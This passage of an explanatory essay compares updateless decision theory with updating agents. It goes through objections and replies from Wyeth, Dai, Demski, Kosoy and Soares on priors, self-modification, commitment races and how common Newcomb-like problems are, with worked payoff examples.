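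He also objects that the UDT agent never corrects its prior. Evidence usually makes an updating agent's initial errors matter less, but the UDT agent in the example keeps weighting A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. If a well-informed prior would have given B only 0.001, the expected value of paying under that prior would have been 0.001 × 1,000 − 0.999 × 10, or about −9 dollars a day. Paying would then be a mistake even by updateless standards, and no later observation would make the agent stop.

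UDT agents can still learn even if the objection holds. In environments that respond only to actions, they make the same choices as an updating agent with the same prior. The tax arises only when some world in the prior rewards an agent for what it would do in another, and Wyeth concedes that such opportunities may never occur in practice.

The problem gets worse the further back the agent looks for its commitments. Wyeth reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that the updateless theorists he consulted don't agree on how far back to go. The strongest version goes back to before the agent existed, when it could have known only what pure reason can establish about the universe.

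Dai's UDT applies the same idea to mathematical beliefs. An agent with limited computing power may start out unsure of the answer to a calculation, or confident in a wrong answer. Wyeth argues that if the agent judges policies by those early beliefs, it could follow a bad strategy forever "simply because it at one point was wrong about math", and he says he "just would not build a robot that way."

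Demski and colleagues, who defend UDT, agree that an updateless agent's initial beliefs are "terrible". They start from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computation. The early probabilities can be almost anything, so a commitment based on them would be more or less arbitrary.

Wyeth wants agents to keep updating at least until they know more than their designers. Designers could prevent a new agent from rewriting itself, or give it a prior that makes early rewrites look unattractive. He also considers an evidential agent that uses all its current knowledge to choose a policy for the future. But if this agent could rewrite itself as soon as it started running, it would choose that policy knowing almost nothing, and would have many of UDT's problems. Wyeth admits the scheme is "heuristic and ramshackle". He suggests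 that people tempted to adopt UDT start from their present beliefs.

### Success on average and success in this world

Wyeth thinks his own field, the study of universal agents such as AIXI, has encouraged the mistake by focusing on large collections of possible environments. An agent can raise its average reward over such a collection by sacrificing reward in one environment for a larger gain in another. In the example, paying in A raises the average by $91 a day.

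Hutter's convergence theorems concern an agent's eventual performance in the environment it is actually in. By that standard, the UDT agent fails in A, where it falls $10 short of the best policy every day. Wyeth calls the theorems "the antidote" because they direct attention to agents that come to do well in the true environment.

However, the theorems don't refute UDT. An agent that refuses to pay does as well as possible in A, but forgoes $1,000 a day in B. Hutter's theorem about self-optimising policies requires a policy that succeeds in every environment in the class. No policy does as well as possible in both A and B, so the theorem doesn't apply. The convergence standard favours refusing only because the designers know they are in A.

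Dai has challenged the assumption that the other worlds are imaginary. In a discussion with Wyeth, he argued that a theory on which every mathematically possible universe exists may be simpler than one that picks out a single universe. Wyeth replied that this apparent simplicity is misleading, because one must still specify which universe is ours. He nevertheless gave about a one-in-three chance to some hypothesis of this kind. If the other universes exist, the agent's payments may benefit someone, but designers who care only about their own world would still object to the payments.

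Wyeth also predicts that agents which become updateless too early will lose out to agents that learn first. The prediction is relevant to which agents to expect as well as which to build, but he offers no model or experiment to support it.

### The case for UDT and its open problems

Demski proposes a compromise in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. The agent follows UDT at every step, but its beliefs take in more of its observations over time. For example, after 1,000 steps it might choose its policy using what it knew after 500. In world A, such an agent might pay at first, but it would eventually "face facts" and stop once the probability of B under its older beliefs fell below about 1%. It could still refuse the $10 in a coin game played recently enough. However, it will abandon some of its earlier commitments, so it may have a reason to rewrite itself to prevent this.

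A well-designed prior might also lead a fully updateless agent to use evidence in the right places. Demski and colleagues describe a coin game in which the predictor asks for $10 on heads, and on tails pays $100 to agents who would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. Suppose the tosses suggest a 95% chance of heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, a policy of paying is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.50 dollars, so a UDT agent refuses. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the UDT agent pays regardless of the practice tosses, so it ignores evidence only when the predictor does too. Demski and colleagues hope for an agent that treats mathematical discoveries in the same way, but they don't yet know how to build one.

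UDT was meant to remove the conflict between the plans an agent would make in advance and the choices it makes later. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai writes that this line of thought has replaced one major open problem with many, and that he is no longer sure UDT is "even on the right track".

One of his puzzles undermines the argument from self-modification. Suppose 90% of a population follows UDT and 10% follows CDT, and random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing each other's type. With the payoffs used above, the UDT agents average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A CDT agent that secretly switched to UDT would lower its own average payoff, so it has no reason to rewrite itself in this population.

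Another puzzle is about races to commit. If two agents must divide $10, each would like to commit to demanding $8 before the other commits to anything. If both commit to $8, their demands total more than $10 and they may get nothing. Updateless agents can make such commitments before they have worked out what the other will do, so thinking less can look like an advantage.

Dai also points out that UDT doesn't allow for agents that care about themselves in particular. A selfish person about to be copied might want the copies to share their money equally, but afterwards each copy would want more for itself. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents care about how the whole world turns out, whereas people seem to care about their own place in it. People also can't inspect their own source code, so it is unclear how they would work out which other agents' decisions depend logically on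 theirs.

Kosoy accepted that these problems were open but disagreed that UDT was a wrong turn. She didn't defend its old formal definitions, but believed the intuition behind it and its recommendations in many specific cases were largely right. She thought later work on learning agents, including her own, supported this view.

Kosoy's answer to the puzzle about mixed populations uses agents that start by seeking their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands. Two sufficiently similar agents would learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, while dissimilar ones might both defect. With three players, one that lowered its demands slowly could exploit the other two. Kosoy withdrew some of her earlier claims while working through the details. Dai found the account plausible if the mathematics worked out, but he thought the approach was new enough that it could still run into a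 serious obstacle.

### How common Newcomb-like problems are

The benefits of building an updateless agent depend on how often others will predict its decisions. Soares has argued that Newcomb-like problems are the norm in human life, because people constantly give away information about how they make decisions. Others judge a person's trustworthiness from first impressions and facial expressions that the person can't fully control. When Soares needed approval for a project at Google, he would pitch it differently to each team leader, depending on how he expected that person to decide.

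His most detailed example is a job interview. A candidate who seems confident gets a job worth $100,000 whether they act boldly or timidly. A candidate who seems shy gets nothing if they act timidly, and loses the equivalent of $10 if they act boldly, because they are laughed at. Candidates seem confident from the start if they are going to act boldly, and shy if they are going to act timidly. Once the interview has begun, a causal reasoner concludes that acting timidly can't lose them the job and may save them $10, so they act timidly. They therefore seem shy from the start and don't get the job.

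Wyeth says there are "essentially no Newcomb-like problems" in the real world, and points out that people have managed without UDT without any real disadvantage. He makes a possible exception for people who are bad at lying about what they would do in other circumstances. He concedes part of Soares's case with that exception, since most people can't completely hide what they are likely to do.

Soares and Wyeth also disagree less than they appear to. Soares criticises CDT, while Wyeth defends EDT as an excellent approximation in practice. In Soares's interview example, an EDT agent gets the job, because boldness is evidence of having seemed confident. The example therefore gives no reason to stop updating. To argue for that, Soares would need common cases in which people benefit from honouring a commitment after learning that it can no longer help them.

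A reader also objected that a correlation between signals and behaviour isn't enough to make a situation Newcomb-like, because the signals would have to be different if the person were going to decide differently. Soares accepted this correction. Another reader suggested that people may seem trustworthy because they value keeping their word, in which case changing their decision theory wouldn't help. Soares says that honour, fairness and reputation usually get people through these situations.

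Artificial agents may be easier to predict than people. Soares and Fallenstein imagine one in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. They also argue that rare cases matter to anyone trying to define the best decision exactly.

### Building an agent and judging its choices

Designers who agreed on the prior and on how often predictors appear could still disagree about rationality. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes as standard lore the idea that being irrational can be better, since a blackmailer will leave alone anyone known to refuse whatever the consequences.

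A causalist designing an agent for a world with blackmailers would build one that refuses to pay, provided the blackmailers could find out about its design. The causalist could still maintain that paying would be the rational choice if a demand did arrive. Demski and colleagues hold that a rational decision theory must recommend itself, but a causalist can reject this requirement because choosing a design and responding to a demand are different acts with different effects. Given a prior and a description of the world, the two sides could agree on which agent to build and which agents are likely to succeed, while disagreeing about whether the agent's refusal is rational.
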